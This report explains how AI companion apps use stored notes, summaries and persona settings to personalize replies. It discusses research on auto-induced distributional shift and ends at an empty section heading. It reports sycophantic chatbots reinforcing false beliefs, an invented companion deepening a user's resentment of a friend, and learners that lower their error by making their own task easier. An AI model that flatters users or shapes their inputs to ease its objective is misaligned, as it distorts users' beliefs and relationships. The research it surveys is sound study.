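# Long-term memory and per-user personalization in AI companion apps as an influence loop

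## How a model with fixed weights can treat each user differently

A companion app lets a user carry on a continuing conversation with an AI character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. The character's words come from a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The model does not learn from the user, but the app keeps notes on each user between conversations and gives the model some of them the next time that user writes. This creates an influence loop in which the notes shape the replies, the replies may shape the user, and what the user says next goes into the notes.

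### The apps and their users

Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* lists Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI as apps built for relationships. People also use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way, although their makers did not design them for it. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) excludes such general-purpose chatbots from its definition of AI companions, mainly because the financial incentives behind them differ. This report uses "companion app" in the same narrow sense. Evidence about general-purpose chatbots is still relevant because several of them also keep notes on their users.

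Memory is a central feature of AI companion apps. Nomi's makers advertise "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul", and Muldoon and Parke count personalization among the three features that all these apps share, along with displays of empathy and human-like traits. New York's legal definition of an "AI companion" requires memory. The system must simulate a sustained relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction. It must also ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

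The number of people who use these apps depends heavily on what one counts. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* gives the firmest figure for a single companion app: in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 3% said they ever use Character.AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. The full results, in Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), show that 4% use any chatbot for companionship.

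Much larger figures are in circulation, but they use broader definitions of companion use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 33% of people aged 15 to 22 across 16 countries had used AI as a companion. The survey counted any AI, and in 14 of the countries Gallup did not select respondents at random, as Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) points out. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", but it includes anyone who uses a chatbot for amusement, and only 8% of the group had used Character.AI in the previous six months.

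The market is also unstable. Character.AI had roughly 12 million active users when its owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The service stayed online, and the Character.AI Team told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the company would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

### Weights, input and reply

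A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, and current systems have billions of them. Training sets these numbers. Software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. After a vast number of these steps, developers usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good replies so that it can hold a conversation. They then stop adjusting the weights and put the model into use.

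A model's weights are its learned parameters. To produce a reply, the computer combines the input text with these weights. The weights are "fixed" in the sense that talking to a user does not change them, whether the user has written one message or ten thousand.

A company can still replace a model whose weights are fixed. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* reports that Character.AI tried to cut its computing bill by simplifying the models behind some conversations, and that users noticed changes in which models they could choose. A companion that suddenly seems different may therefore be running on a new model, for reasons unrelated to that user. Researchers studying how an app adapts to one person have to rule this out first.

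How can something fixed give different people different answers? Ordinary arithmetic has the same property. In the function *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 2, the 3 and the 2 never change, yet *f*(1) is 5 and *f*(10) is 32. A language model is a function of this general kind, with billions of constants where this one has two, and with text in place of *x*. Its output is a list of probabilities for the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Researchers often write θ for the weights and describe the model as

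*p*θ(next token | input),

the probability of each possible next token given the input, with θ held constant. Software picks one token from the list, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

If a model's input ends with "My sister is practising the", piano and violin are both likely continuations. Adding the sentence "My sister's cello exam is on Friday." before it makes cello far more likely than either. The model needs no training on this particular sister, because it learned in training a general tendency to make continuations fit the text before them. Personalization through stored text relies on the same effect.

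Software usually picks the next token at random, favoring tokens with higher probability, so the same input can produce different replies. A single surprising answer is therefore weak evidence that an app has adapted to someone. A better test is to compare what the model tends to say with and without a given piece of text in its input.

A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at one time, up to a maximum number of tokens. In a companion app, the window typically holds a system prompt, any notes about the user, the conversation so far, and the newest message. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company writes and the user normally does not see. It might give the character's name and manner and list subjects to avoid. The app assembles all this text again for every reply. A fact about the user can affect the answer only if it is in the window or the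 training data.

Information in the context window does not always affect the reply either. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry information from one session to the next, reviews tests in which models made poor use of material in the middle of a long input, and others in which models could only handle inputs well when they were far shorter than the advertised maximum. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024, and models have changed a good deal since, but it still seems that an app can supply a note about a user without the note making any difference to the reply.

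### Three ways to personalize

A company could adapt its character to each user by changing the model's weights. Training and running a full copy of a large model for every customer would be very expensive, so the more practical versions leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of additional weights. Ding and colleagues describe research systems of this kind, including TMEM, which stores information from an interaction in add-on weights so that it can adapt without repeatedly processing the same long text. The drawback is that information in weights is spread across many numbers, so nobody can find the sentence about a user's divorce and delete it, as they could in a text file. The weights also don't record which conversation produced a given change.

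A second option is for the company to collect conversations or ratings from all its users, retrain one shared model on them, and release the new version to everyone. This can change an app's character profoundly, but it adapts the model to users as a group rather than to each one. If most people give high ratings to replies that agree with them, the next version will probably agree more with everyone, including the minority who find it irritating. Retraining is also not a reliable way to give the model facts about a particular user, such as that they have a friend called Beth, and its effects don't reach users until the next release.

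The remaining method leaves the weights alone and adds stored text to the input. For example, the software or the user records that she has a friend called Beth, and the app places that line in the context window when it seems relevant. The change takes effect at the next message and affects no other user. Because the note is in plain language, people can in principle read, correct or remove it. Ding and colleagues say the approach is attractive because it adapts over time "without retraining or weight updates". Users write some of this text deliberately. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions about how to treat them and 16% had customized its personality.

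A company can combine these methods, for instance by retraining a shared model every few months while keeping separate notes on each user. The influence loop this report examines operates through the notes. Stored context means everything an app keeps about one user between sessions and puts back into the model's input, including memories, summaries, settings and descriptions of the character's personality.

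Personalization through stored text isn't necessarily weaker than personalization through retraining. A line in the context window can change a reply completely, as in the cello example. Ding and colleagues also warn that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence if the system retrieves it more strongly. Fixed weights guarantee only that whatever an app has learned about a particular user is stored outside the model, in a record that somebody could inspect.

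### Ten evenings with one user

In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 53% of the broad group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

In this invented case, Joan keeps quarrelling with her friend Beth, and every evening after a quarrel she opens a companion app and talks to a character called Robin. She begins with exactly the same words on the first evening and the tenth.

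| | First evening | Tenth evening |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | θ | θ, unchanged |
| System prompt | Robin is a warm and loyal friend | The same |
| Stored context | Empty | Beth often cancels at the last minute. Joan feels that Beth takes her for granted. Joan likes it when Robin takes her side. Relationship: close friend. |
| Joan's opening message | She has had a fight with Beth | The same |
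| Robin's reply | Asks what happened and how Beth might see it | Sympathizes that Beth has let her down again, and wonders whether the friendship is worth the trouble |

Apart from random token sampling, the whole difference between the two replies comes from the stored context. If an engineer deleted those four sentences before the tenth conversation, Robin would treat Joan as it did on the first evening. If the engineer copied them into the account of another user with the same character and model, and that user opened with Joan's words, Robin would reply as it does to Joan. This example is invented, so it can't show whether real apps produce such a sharp contrast.

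The second of the four sentences began as a suggestion from Robin. On the third evening, Joan complained that Beth had arrived forty minutes late, and Robin replied that Beth might be taking her for granted. Joan had not put it that way before, but the phrase seemed to fit, and she used it herself the next evening. The app's software, which scans each conversation for details worth saving, then recorded it as a fact about how Joan feels.

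The note accurately records what Joan said on the fourth evening, but it leaves out where the thought came from. Perhaps Beth does take her for granted and Robin helped Joan see it, as a good friend might have. Perhaps Joan would have reached the same view on her own by the weekend. Or perhaps a passing irritation was given a name and grew into a grievance because the name came up again every evening. The stored sentence is the same in all three cases, so the model that receives it on the tenth evening cannot tell which one happened.

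Hannah Kirk and colleagues, whom Muldoon and Parke quote, describe relationships between people and AI systems as a setting in which "preferences and perceptions evolve through mutual influence". Machine-learning researchers use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Both descriptions raise the question of whether, on Joan's tenth evening, the app is responding partly to changes it has helped to cause in her.

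## What companion apps store and how it returns to the conversation

On the fourth evening, Joan told Robin that Beth takes her for granted. By the tenth evening, that remark was a line in the text the app gives the model before each reply. The software had to select the remark, write it as a note, fit it in with older notes and retrieve it at the right moment, and each of those choices affects what the model receives about Joan.

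A companion app's memory store is the set of notes it keeps from past conversations. The app follows one set of rules to choose what to save (the write step) and another to choose what to retrieve for a given reply (the retrieval step). Companion companies describe both steps in very general terms, but *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the storage format, prompts and forgetting rule of a memory system for language models. The researchers used this system to build an AI companion called SiliconFriend.

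### How a remark becomes a note

MemoryBank first saves the conversation, including the companion's replies, with timestamps. A year of transcripts would be far too long to give the model for every reply, so the software also needs shorter versions.

One way to shorten a conversation is to have a second language model extract facts from it. In Rikka, an assistant app that isn't built for companionship, a fast model monitors the chat for facts worth remembering, such as the user's name or dietary restrictions, and the app saves each one as a separate entry, according to its documentation. If Joan's fourth evening covered Beth, a bad day at work and a recipe for lentil soup, only a few entries would remain, including "Joan feels that Beth takes her for granted."

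That entry simplifies the conversation. Joan might have added that she would probably feel differently in the morning, or that Beth has a new baby and is exhausted. The entry also omits Robin's part in it. Ding and colleagues use "provenance" for the source, time and processing behind a piece of stored information, and count it among six properties that make such information governable. With provenance, the entry might read "Joan took up Robin's suggestion that Beth takes her for granted", which would give a model some reason to treat it with care.

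MemoryBank relies on summaries rather than separate facts. The software prompts the language model to summarize each day's events, then to condense the daily summaries into one overall account. It also sends the model each day's dialogue with the request "please summarize the user's personality traits and emotions", and the model later condenses the daily answers into a single description of the user.

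The portrait involves much more guesswork than the event summary. Joan has talked about one friend and a few quarrels, and a model that has to name her personality traits must generalize from that. It could easily produce "Joan is sensitive to feeling unappreciated." This might be true, but it is a claim about Joan in general based entirely on evenings when she opened the app because she was upset.

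The software also has to decide how new notes fit with old ones. If the store already contains "Beth is Joan's closest friend" and a new note about Beth arrives, the software can keep both, replace the older one, or have a model merge them into something like "Joan's friendship with Beth has become strained", which Joan never said. Merging saves space, but Ding and colleagues warn that it can lose the exact date or detail a later action needs, even if the summary still scores well on recall, and repeated rewriting can introduce new errors.

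### How the note gets back into the conversation

After ten evenings Joan's app holds only a few notes, but a long-standing user may have thousands, and the app has to choose among them. Many systems choose notes that are similar in meaning to the current conversation. A program called an encoder turns each note into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. MemoryBank encodes every turn of conversation and every event summary in advance. When the user writes, it encodes the current conversation and looks for the closest stored vectors.

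Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let Joan's new message about a fight with Beth have the vector (0.8, 0.6), the note about being taken for granted (0.6, 0.8), and a note about lentil soup (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so a standard way to measure similarity is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

- message and Beth note: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
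- message and soup note: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The app would retrieve the note about Beth and leave out the one about soup. This is sensible, but it can also produce a lopsided selection, because a message about a quarrel will tend to resemble notes about earlier quarrels more than a note about the weekend when Beth helped Joan move house. The notes that the model receives could then all be accurate and still give too negative a picture of Beth.

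Newer systems try to improve memory by linking related events. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on artificial histories of ten users, with about 800 events in total. Systems that linked related interactions identified preferences more precisely than a similarity search over raw dialogue, and used less text. They still had trouble maintaining a coherent picture of the user over long periods and across subjects.

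Kindroid uses a simpler method, a journal whose entries return when a keyword comes up, according to Cave's *AI Companions That Remember You* (2026), a comparison by the maker of a competing app. An entry tied to "Beth" would return whenever Joan named her friend, whether she was complaining about her or choosing her a birthday present, but not if Joan wrote only "guess who let me down again".

MemoryBank always puts the overall event summary and the portrait of the user into the prompt, along with any notes that the search finds. If Joan asks for help with her soup, the model still receives the claim that she is sensitive to feeling unappreciated. That claim is the least certain statement about her, but it is in the prompt for every reply, while the particular events behind it are included only when the search retrieves them.

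A model may not use a note properly even when the system retrieves the right one. To test SiliconFriend, Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT play 15 invented users over ten days of conversation. They then asked 194 questions about those conversations, half in English and half in Chinese, and human annotators scored the results. In English, the three versions of SiliconFriend retrieved the right memory for 76% to 81% of the questions. The version that used ChatGPT as its language model scored 0.72 out of 1 for correct answers. The versions that used two smaller models scored 0.44 and 0.48, although they retrieved the right memory slightly more often.

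The test used 2023 models and simulated users, so the scores are weak evidence about current apps. One published question was which ways of relieving stress SiliconFriend had recommended a week earlier, and all three versions correctly repeated the advice. A memory store can therefore preserve the companion's own suggestions as well as facts about the user, and repeating those suggestions counts as a success in the test.

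### A formula for forgetting

A store that only grows will fill up with old trivia. MemoryBank borrows its solution from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a psychologist who measured how quickly people forget what they have learned. The formula is

*R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*)

where *R* is the fraction of the information that remains, *e* is about 2.718, *t* is the time since the system stored or last recalled the item, and *S* is the strength of the memory. *S* starts at 1. Each time the system recalls the item in conversation, *S* rises by 1 and *t* goes back to 0. A higher *R* makes the system less likely to forget the item.

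Zhong and colleagues do not give a unit for *t*. If *t* is in days and the note about Beth never comes up again, then after a week *R* = *e*^(−7/1) ≈ 0.0009, and the note is almost forgotten. If the app instead recalls the note on each of the next five evenings, *S* rises to 6, and a week after the last recall *R* = *e*^(−7/6) ≈ 0.31.

| Times recalled | *S* | *R* one day after last use | *R* seven days after last use |
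|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

Zhong and colleagues call the rule exploratory and highly simplified, and MemoryBank also works without it. Under the rule, the note survives because the software keeps using it, whether or not it is true or important to Joan. If Robin brings up Beth because of the note, and Joan then talks about Beth, the next search will probably find the same note and strengthen it again. That would be a small influence loop inside the memory store, even if Joan's opinion of Beth never changed.

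### Memories, relationship settings and persona settings

Stored context includes relationship settings and persona settings as well as memories. A relationship setting is a stored status, such as friend or partner, or a score or level that changes how the character behaves. Persona settings are the text or controls that define the character's personality for one user. Changing each of the three has a different effect. Without the memory of Beth, Robin would be as warm as before but would have to ask who she is. If the relationship setting were changed to "mentor", Robin would still know about Beth but might push Joan to work on the friendship. With a new persona setting, Robin could become sarcastic while still knowing about Beth and remaining Joan's friend.

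Replika keeps these apart to some extent. It tells users that changing the character's name or gender leaves its memories and their relationship intact. In practice, the two can overlap. One of the notes in Joan's store, "Joan likes it when Robin takes her side," is written as a memory about Joan but works as an instruction about how Robin should behave.

Replika's help pages, which carry no dates, cover all three kinds of stored context:

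| What Replika stores | Kind | Who writes it | Can the user see it? | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the Memory tab | Memory | The software or the user | Yes | Yes, by adding or removing entries |
| A deeper layer of patterns from past conversations | Memory | The software | No | Only indirectly |
| Relationship status | Relationship setting | The user | Yes | Yes, but most options need a paid plan |
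| Experience points and level | Relationship setting, if they affect replies | The software | Yes | By chatting more |
| Backstory | Persona setting | The user | Yes | Yes |
| Traits, such as "Sassy" | Persona setting | The user, by purchase | Yes | Yes, by buying more |

### How different apps keep memories

According to Replika's *Profile Information*, users can open the Memory tab to read what the app has saved, or ask the character what it knows about them. The tab is more reliable, because the character's answer is a generated reply like any other and may be incomplete or wrong. Replika also describes a deeper system, outside the tab, that draws on patterns from the overall conversation history and gradually builds a sense of the user's personality. The company says memory works best when left to run automatically, and advises users to delete entries only when necessary.

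Replika also says that its memory system personalizes replies "without retaining a permanent record of your conversations". But according to Replika's *Is the chat history infinite?*, users can view only the last four months of chat, while the companion "retains everything it has learned since the beginning". These statements seem to conflict, but they could both be true if the software turns conversations into notes and later discards the transcripts. Joan could then read a year-old note about Beth but not the conversation it came from, so she could not check whether the thought was originally her own.

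Stored context can also come from outside the conversation. In its App Store listing, Replika invites users to connect other apps so that it can bring in context from them.

Nomi gives its notes more structure. In a November 2025 article that reads like an advertisement, Nerdbot (2025) described the app's Mind Map as new. According to Cave, the map is a graph and searchable table of the people, places and goals in a user's life, and users can open, correct and reprioritize the entries. The first map takes about 500 messages to form. Nomi says in its App Store listing that each character has short- and long-term memory across private and group chats, so a remark that Joan made to one character in private could affect how that character behaves in a group.

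Cave's account, as of October 2026, lists several layers of memory in Kindroid. Users write "key memories" themselves. A paid layer gives the model a less detailed version of recent messages, which can number in the thousands, and a separate feature handles long-term recall. Subscribers also get "Learned Context", short notes that the app writes about them. Joan could therefore write one line about Beth and the software could write another, and the same model would receive both.

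Character.AI seems to leave far more to the user. Cave describes a 400-character memory box that the model always receives, plus 15 pinned messages for free users and 30 for subscribers, and says that nothing carries over between sessions automatically. Cave has a commercial interest in making its rivals' memory look limited, so its account needs checking against the app. If it is right, Joan would have had to type the note about Beth into the box herself, because Character.AI would not have written it for her.

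Among general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT has moved furthest toward automatic notes. Cave dates ChatGPT's new memory system to June 4, 2026, and describes a background process that goes through past chats and writes a profile of the user. OpenAI says it built the system to deal with stale and incorrect memories and to handle hundreds of millions of users over several years. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, users can view a summary page that groups the stored information into areas such as work, hobbies and travel, and can choose "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again" for individual entries. Going by its wording, the second option only stops ChatGPT from mentioning an entry, which could still affect its replies.

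### Relationship status, levels and mood

A relationship setting can affect every reply even though it contains no facts about the user. According to Replika's *How do I change my relationship status?*, users can choose friend, romantic partner, sibling or mentor, and each status sets the tone of the chat. "Friend" is laid-back, while users who choose "mentor" tell the character that they are working on goals and want encouragement. Every option except friend requires a subscription. Users make this choice openly and can reverse it, so it is the easiest part of stored context to understand.

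The effect of levels is less clear. Users earn experience points by chatting, with no daily limit, and the points raise the level. Replika says that between levels 10 and 30 the character may try out different topics to find what interests the user, that by around level 30 it knows the user better, and that by level 50 it is usually well established. The level number might go into the model's input and change its behavior directly, or it might have no effect and just rise along with the number of memories. The help pages are consistent with either explanation.

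Mood gives users a more direct reason to return. According to Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?*, "More interaction means a happier Replika with a better mood!" Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says the mood also depends on what users say and how many gifts or coins they give. The app records Joan's attention and spending and uses them to set the character's mood, which Joan then experiences. This is a very simple influence loop that would not need a language model.

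### Who writes the character

Users have the most direct control over the character's persona. Replika says the backstory users write comes up in conversation and subtly influences tone. It recommends short, positive statements in the third person, such as "Catrina is friendly", because the system handles negatives poorly. According to *How do Traits and Interests work?*, Replika also sells ready-made traits that change the character's manner and "interests" that supply knowledge of a subject. Nomi offers customizable backstories and Shared Notes that help shape the character's identity.

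The model can write part of its own persona this way. Replika encourages users to add new traits to the backstory as they discover more about their companion, but the model often made those traits up on the spot. Suppose Robin says one evening that it can't stand people who turn up late. Joan finds this funny and adds it to the backstory. The remark is now a standing instruction, so Robin will react more harshly the next time Beth is late. Any record of authorship would credit Joan because she wrote the sentence, although the idea came from the model.

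Automatic memory systems can store a character's claims about itself without the user's help. MemoryBank saves both sides of the conversation, so its search can find the character's claims as well as the user's.

### What investigators found inside six apps

Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, examined what the apps leave behind rather than their help pages, which describe what a company wants users to know. They installed Replika, Kindroid, Character.AI, Linky.AI, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI on a simulated Android phone with full access to its files, intercepted the traffic between each app and its servers, and searched the phone's storage.

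Replika kept an unencrypted database of conversations on the phone, and a table called "memory_fact_v3" with facts about the user. To see what the table would store, Comeaux and colleagues had another language model chat with Replika while playing different Myers-Briggs personality types. The table ended up containing interests and personality traits that the app had identified algorithmically. This is good evidence that at least one large companion app stores conclusions about its users as well as facts they have stated, much as MemoryBank does. Some saved conversations also included what the researchers call the bot's internal thoughts. The model may have been writing about itself, but the study doesn't show whether these thoughts return to its input.

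Kindroid's files contained the character's backstory, memories specific to the user, and instructions about communication style. This fits the distinction between memories and persona settings and partly confirms Cave's description. The files were encrypted, but the password was the user's ID, so the researchers could decrypt them. Kindroid kept its main conversation logs on a cloud service, while Character.AI kept its logs on its own servers.

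The apps also collected a lot of usage data that doesn't look like stored context. Linky.AI logged which characters people talked to, how often, when and from where, and calculated engagement scores. Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI, which shared a back end, logged up to 41 measures of behavior per user. Advertising software received much of this information. The data would count as stored context only if it went back into the model's input, which Comeaux and colleagues could not check directly because they did not see the prompts that the companies' servers assembled.

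Deletion had different effects in different apps. Clearing a conversation in Linky.AI started a new one but left the old messages in the database. Deleting a Replika account emptied the main database, but complete conversations remained in crash logs on the phone. Kindroid's data was no longer reachable after an account deletion, and Character.AI's server stopped returning messages that a user had deleted. A character can't necessarily use a file left on a phone. But Replika had no way to delete a single message, so Joan could remove the note about Beth and still leave the conversation that produced it. No public information rules out the software creating the same note from that conversation again.

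### What the companies do not disclose

The largest gap is in the rules for writing and retrieving memories. Replika's help pages do not explain how the app decides which remarks to store, whether it distinguishes the user's ideas from the character's, what happens when two notes conflict, or how many notes reach the model for each reply. Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, told Digital Trends that much of the app's "secret sauce" has to remain secret. He was talking about the company's model and training data, so this doesn't prove that Nomi has refused to explain its memory rules, but it suggests that outsiders shouldn't expect much detail.

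Replika says that its AI learns from votes and reactions to messages, and that upvoting a correct memory helps to reinforce it. "Learns" could mean several things here. Suppose Joan upvotes a reply in which Robin takes her side. The app might save a note that she likes this, or make existing notes about Beth easier to retrieve. Either change would affect only her. Or the company might use her vote to retrain its shared model, which would affect everyone.

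The help pages also give reasons not to assume that memory caused a change in a character's behavior. Replika combines its own models with other companies' models and with scripted dialogue, so a reply may not come from a language model. Replika also warns that an update can make a character seem different until the user has chatted with it for a while. To tell whether Joan's notes caused a change in Robin, an investigator would need the exact text that the model received each evening, and none of these companies' public pages offers users a way to see it.

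## Self-induced distributional shift and the loop for a single user

An investigator who had the exact text the model received on each of Joan's ten evenings could see when the note about Beth appeared and how Joan's messages grew angrier afterwards, but could not tell from it whether Robin's replies had caused the change. Machine-learning researchers study the general version of this problem as auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), also called self-induced distributional shift.

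### When a system changes its own inputs

A system's input distribution describes which inputs it might receive and how often each kind arrives. Many machine-learning methods assume that this distribution stays the same whatever the system does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term ADS for changes in this distribution that the system's own behavior causes. If a crash-prediction program that learned from summer data encounters snowy roads, its inputs have shifted, but this isn't ADS because the program didn't cause the snow.

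Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) can be desirable. For example, a good collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents some of the collisions it predicts. Whether a companion app changes its user for better or worse therefore has to be argued separately.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift, using *x* for the input and *y* for the outcome that the system tries to predict. Covariate shift is a change in *P*(*x*), the probability of each input. It would happen if a news site had 50 moderate readers and 50 with extreme views, and inflammatory articles drove away 30 of the moderates. The mix of readers would change, though each remaining reader would click on the same things as before. Concept shift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each outcome given the input. It would happen if all 100 readers stayed but the moderates started clicking on three in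 ten inflammatory articles instead of one in ten.

### Incentives that a learner may or may not discover

A news site scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its readers more predictable, for instance by driving away the ones it finds hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed, and pursued, and none of these terms implies that the program wants anything. An incentive is present when a behavior would raise the system's performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behavior more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually does so.

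An incentive can be present but hidden from the learner. If the news site's program adjusts itself only according to whether it predicted the latest click correctly, it gets no signal that driving moderates away last week made this week's clicks easier to predict. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or because another strategy works better. This makes a learner's good behavior hard to interpret, so Krueger and colleagues designed two tests simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

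In the prediction test, a program predicts two random numbers in every round. Both have an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly 0 instead of random.

The second number has a variance of 1, so predicting *c* for it produces an expected squared error of 1 + *c*². A prediction of 0 gives an error of 1. A prediction just above 0.5 gives about 1.25, but it removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. If that variance is also 1, a program that always predicts 0 has a total error of 2 per round, while one that keeps predicting just above 0.5 has a total of about 1.25. The second program fails the test because it lowers its error by making the task easier.

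The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| | It cooperated last round | It defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| It defects now | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more in the current round than cooperating, whatever it did last round, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation still counts as failure here because the researchers set the agent to maximize only the current round's reward. An agent that mostly cooperates gives up reward now and benefits from the better situation this creates in the next round.

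Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a slower process that compares results and keeps what scored best. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The researchers did not change what counted as a good score, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests, and failed more often when the comparisons were more frequent.

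The payoffs may explain this. An agent that switches from cooperation to defection earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 in every later round, while a steady cooperator keeps earning 0. A learner that considers one round at a time cannot take the later losses into account, but a process that ranks whole learners tends to keep those whose earlier moves have put them in a good position. Consistent with this explanation, when Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer-loop algorithm, cooperation appeared only if that algorithm summed rewards over more than one round.

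Cooperation didn't strictly require an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. With no outer loop and only the current reward to maximize, a Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues display. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and defects after defecting, when the reward is −1/2. Its estimates therefore mix up the effect of the current move with the effect of the previous one.

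This result is fragile, however. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 ended in cooperation, and the researchers had to start the agent in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of a defection that went badly. Without that start, the Q-learning agent always learned to defect.

A companion app's model isn't learning while it talks to Joan, so between updates there is no learner to reveal an incentive to. But a company that retrains the model or compares versions of the app may be running something like an outer loop.

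### Readers who change by design

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender chooses the top article for a reader. The simulation is designed so that this choice always increases that type of reader's interest in that type of article. The choice also makes such readers more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the article. The recommender learns only to predict the next click.

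With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. But the additional shift occurred only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. At low accuracy, there was less shift with population-based training than with ordinary training. It seems a recommender has to predict clicks fairly well before selection can favor the more indirect way of raising its score, which is to change the readers' interests or the mix of readers. The 60% figure is specific to this toy site and can't be applied to a companion app.

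The readers changed even without an outer loop, which is the more useful observation for companion apps. The researchers had built a world in which seeing an article changes a reader, so any recommender would have had some effect.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners among several copies of the environment. If a learner makes a sacrifice now, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the two tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was when the population was small and learners were compared after every step, in which case they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

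On the simulated news site, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to that environment because the copies diverge, and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. A companion app would have this problem in an extreme form, since no user would have a continuing relationship with Robin if it moved to a different user every evening.

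### What can shift when there is only one user

In the simulated news site, covariate shift changes the proportions of different types of reader. Joan is one person, so for her covariate shift has to mean a change in what she brings to the app, such as her mood or the subjects she raises. Concept shift is a change in how she reacts to the same reply.

If Beth comes up in three of Joan's ten conversations in March and seven of ten in May, that is covariate shift. Suppose that in March Joan usually accepted Robin's suggestion that Beth was probably just tired, but in May it annoys her. That is concept shift only if the suggestion hasn't changed. If Robin now words it more coldly, Joan may be reacting to the wording.

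Covariate shift can happen without the user changing her mind. If Joan finds Robin comforting after a quarrel, she may start to open the app mainly after quarrels and ignore it on good days. The app then receives angrier messages on average, even if Joan is no angrier over the week. This is much like moderate readers leaving the news site, except that here Joan's good days disappear from the data.

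The input to a companion app's model includes the app's own notes as well as Joan's message. When the app writes a note, it changes its own input, which fits the definition of ADS even if Joan has not changed at all. Every companion app with a memory would meet the definition this way, so this alone is not an interesting result. The interesting claim is that the app's replies change what Joan brings to it or how she receives what it says, and evidence about the notes alone can't establish that.

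### A shift that nothing selects for

A system can cause ADS without having an incentive to. Krueger and colleagues point out that a behavior may still occur by accident after a designer has removed or hidden the incentive for it. They also note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. On Joan's tenth evening, Robin sympathizes with her against Beth because the model continues text in a way that fits the notes. That might deepen Joan's resentment even if nobody ever rewarded the model for doing so.

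*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how this could happen. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts or the person's interests do not warrant. The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, she states one of the claims as her opinion, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it. A sycophantic reply gives her whichever piece of evidence, true or invented, would best support what she just said. She then updates her belief by the rules of probability, without knowing that the chatbot might be biased.

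The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never reached 99% confidence in the false claim when the chatbot was always impartial, but about half did when it always validated them. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues emphasize that this chatbot does not aim to convince the user of either claim. Each sycophantic reply strengthens whatever opinion she has just expressed. The simulation has no memory store, and the user's own belief is enough to carry the effect from one round to the next. Stored context gives the effect a second place to persist. Because the simulated user is an idealized reasoner, it is unclear how strongly real people respond to such replies.

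### How performative prediction differs

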